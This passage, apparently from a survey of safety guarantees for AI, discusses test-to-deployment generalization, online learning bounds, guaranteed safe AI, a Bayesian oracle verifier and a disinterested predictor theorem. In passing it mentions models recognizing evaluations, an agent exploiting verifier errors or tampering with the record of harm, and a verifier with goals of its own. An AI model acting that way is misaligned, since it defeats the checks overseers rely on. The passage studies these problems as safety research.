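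Good behavior can also fail to carry over to new inputs for more ordinary reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training older Claude models on cases resembling a test improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over better and reduced the model's own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. A held-out bound from the first test would be valid in both cases, but only for inputs like those in that test.

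One remedy is to make tests more like real use. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes a method that replays earlier conversations with a new model before its release. OpenAI found that the method improved risk estimates and made models less likely to recognize that they were being evaluated. But the people in those conversations were using an older model, and they may ask a more capable one for different things.

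### Models that produce their own data

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own actions, so changing the model also changes the data. A new version may have low error on the situations an earlier version encountered but higher error on the ones it encounters itself.

Suppose a robot learns to imitate a driver and makes a mistake in 1% of the situations the driver met. If the robot stayed in familiar situations, it would make one mistake on an average trip of 100 steps. But if a mistake takes it off the road, where it has never learned what to do, it may get every later step wrong. In that case it averages about 37 mistakes per trip, although the 1% figure was correct.

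The PAC-Bayes bounds for robots avoid this problem by counting a whole run as one example, and the bounds for fine-tuned language models similarly count a whole answer as one. Each new model then gets its own error estimate on the same set of environments or prompts. This works as long as deploying the model doesn't change which environments or prompts come next. It would fail in an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, where human drivers get used to autonomous cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, so that a million safe test miles no longer represent conditions on the road.

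### Guarantees for any sequence of inputs

Some learning theory makes no assumption about where the inputs come from. In *online learning*, a learner makes one prediction at a time and sees the right answer after each. Suppose it has 1,000 candidate rules for a two-class problem, and one of them is never wrong. The learner predicts whatever the majority of the remaining rules predict, then discards every rule that was wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the learner makes at most nine mistakes, even if an adversary picks every input.

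If no rule is perfect, the learner can give each rule a weight that shrinks with its mistakes, and follow a rule drawn at random according to the weights. With N rules and T predictions, a suitable choice of weights guarantees that

average error of the learner ≤ average error of the best rule + √(ln N / (2T)),

where the learner's error is an average over its random choices. The last term is the same as the penalty in the union bound, apart from the confidence term. For 1,000 rules and 10,000 predictions, it is about 1.9 percentage points.

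The usefulness of this guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that at least one rule does well on the whole sequence. If the inputs change and every rule fails, the guarantee still holds, but the learner fails too. The second is that mistakes are tolerable and the learner receives feedback on them. The guarantee limits the total number of mistakes but doesn't rule out a mistake on the next input, so it offers little protection if a single failure would be a disaster. The martingale bounds for language models also don't require i.i.d. data, but they cover only the contexts in the training text.

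### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to rule out harm before it happens. They propose building AI systems with three components:

- a *world model*, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't

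They call this family of approaches *guaranteed safe AI* and compare it with the development of civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory helped lower the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested, so the guarantee can hold even when deployment inputs don't resemble test inputs. But the world model must include every effect that matters for safety, or be conservative. Engineers can do this for a bridge because the relevant physics is well understood. An AI system that talks to millions of people would need a model of how people respond. If researchers learn that model from data, they again face the question of whether a learned model is accurate in situations unlike those in its data. Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge that concepts such as harm are hard to define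 formally.

### A committee of theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a verifier that considers a list of theories about the world instead of a single model. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which the verifier updates by Bayes' rule as data come in. Each theory also gives a probability that a proposed action would cause harm. If we knew that the true theory was on the list, we could be safe by using the highest probability of harm that any theory gave, but an implausible theory could then block every action. The verifier therefore needs to drop implausible theories without dropping the true one.

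One Bayesian bound does not need i.i.d. data. If the true theory has prior probability π, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior probability never falls below δπ, however long the system runs. The proof resembles the use of Markov's inequality in PAC-Bayes. The reciprocal of the posterior never increases on average, so the probability that it ever exceeds 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ.

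The verifier ranks the theories by their current probability. It keeps a theory on its list if the theory's probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δπ, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory never leaves the list. The highest harm probability given by any theory on the list is then an upper limit on the true harm probability.

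Bengio and colleagues tested this on a game with ten possible actions and 1,024 equally likely theories about their rewards. A reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. A 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 1 in 20,000. At the start, all 1,024 theories pass this test, so the verifier judges each action by whichever theory gives it the highest risk of an explosion. Verifiers with α near zero rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but earned little reward. With α near 1, explosions were frequent, and the verifier usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing one.

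The key assumption is that the true theory is on the list. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post, objects that nobody can check this independently. Confirming that the list contains an adequate theory of the world is about as hard as the safety problem the bound is meant to solve. The post considers the theorem sound and the assumption openly stated, but says there is no fallback if the assumption fails.

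A longer list makes the assumption more plausible, but it also makes the verifier more cautious. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to describe and its prior probability is 2^−1,000, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.05 × 2^−1,000. A huge number of theories could then stay on the list for a long time.

Bengio and colleagues list further open problems, including how to compute the probabilities for realistic theories and how to stop an agent from exploiting errors in the estimates. They also consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm. As long as the record is accurate, a theory that predicts harm and a theory that predicts recorded harm fit any data equally well. With a small enough α, both are likely to stay on the list, so the verifier can block the first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harmful.

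### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The verifier could be dangerous if it were a capable model with goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a suitable training method is unlikely to produce such a model. The paper's predictor estimates the probability that statements are true, including statements about the harm an action would cause. Its training data separate facts from claims, so "the author wrote X" isn't treated as the same kind of evidence as a measurement of X. The training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world.

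They call a predictor *dangerous* if using it, with a guardrail based on its own harm estimates, would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than an allowed amount. Their theorem is

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Randomly initialized predictors are grouped so that those in each group have nearly the same training loss. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group, and C limits the factor by which training can increase that fraction. The proof takes only a few lines because the inequality follows almost directly from these definitions.

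The bound's usefulness therefore depends on the size of C and R, which Bengio and colleagues do not compute. If R were 10⁻¹² and C were a million, the probability would be at most one in a million. If C were 10¹² with the same R, the bound would be vacuous. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors across different questions, and that C is modest because nothing in the training rewards such coordination.

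Both arguments are open to question. All of a neural network's answers come from the same weights, so one error in the weights can distort many answers in the same direction, and coordinated errors may be much more common than a count of possible answers suggests. R is also hard to measure, because randomly initialized networks almost never have a low loss, so sampling them reveals little about the groups that matter. As for C, experiments by Jiang and colleagues show that networks with nearly the same training loss can generalize quite differently depending on how they were trained. Training can thus favor some networks over others with the same loss, even when nobody intended it to.

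The theorem measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, so it doesn't cover hazards that can't be inferred from that data. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, the safety of an agent built around the predictor, or reinforcement learning that rewards the predictor for real-world results.
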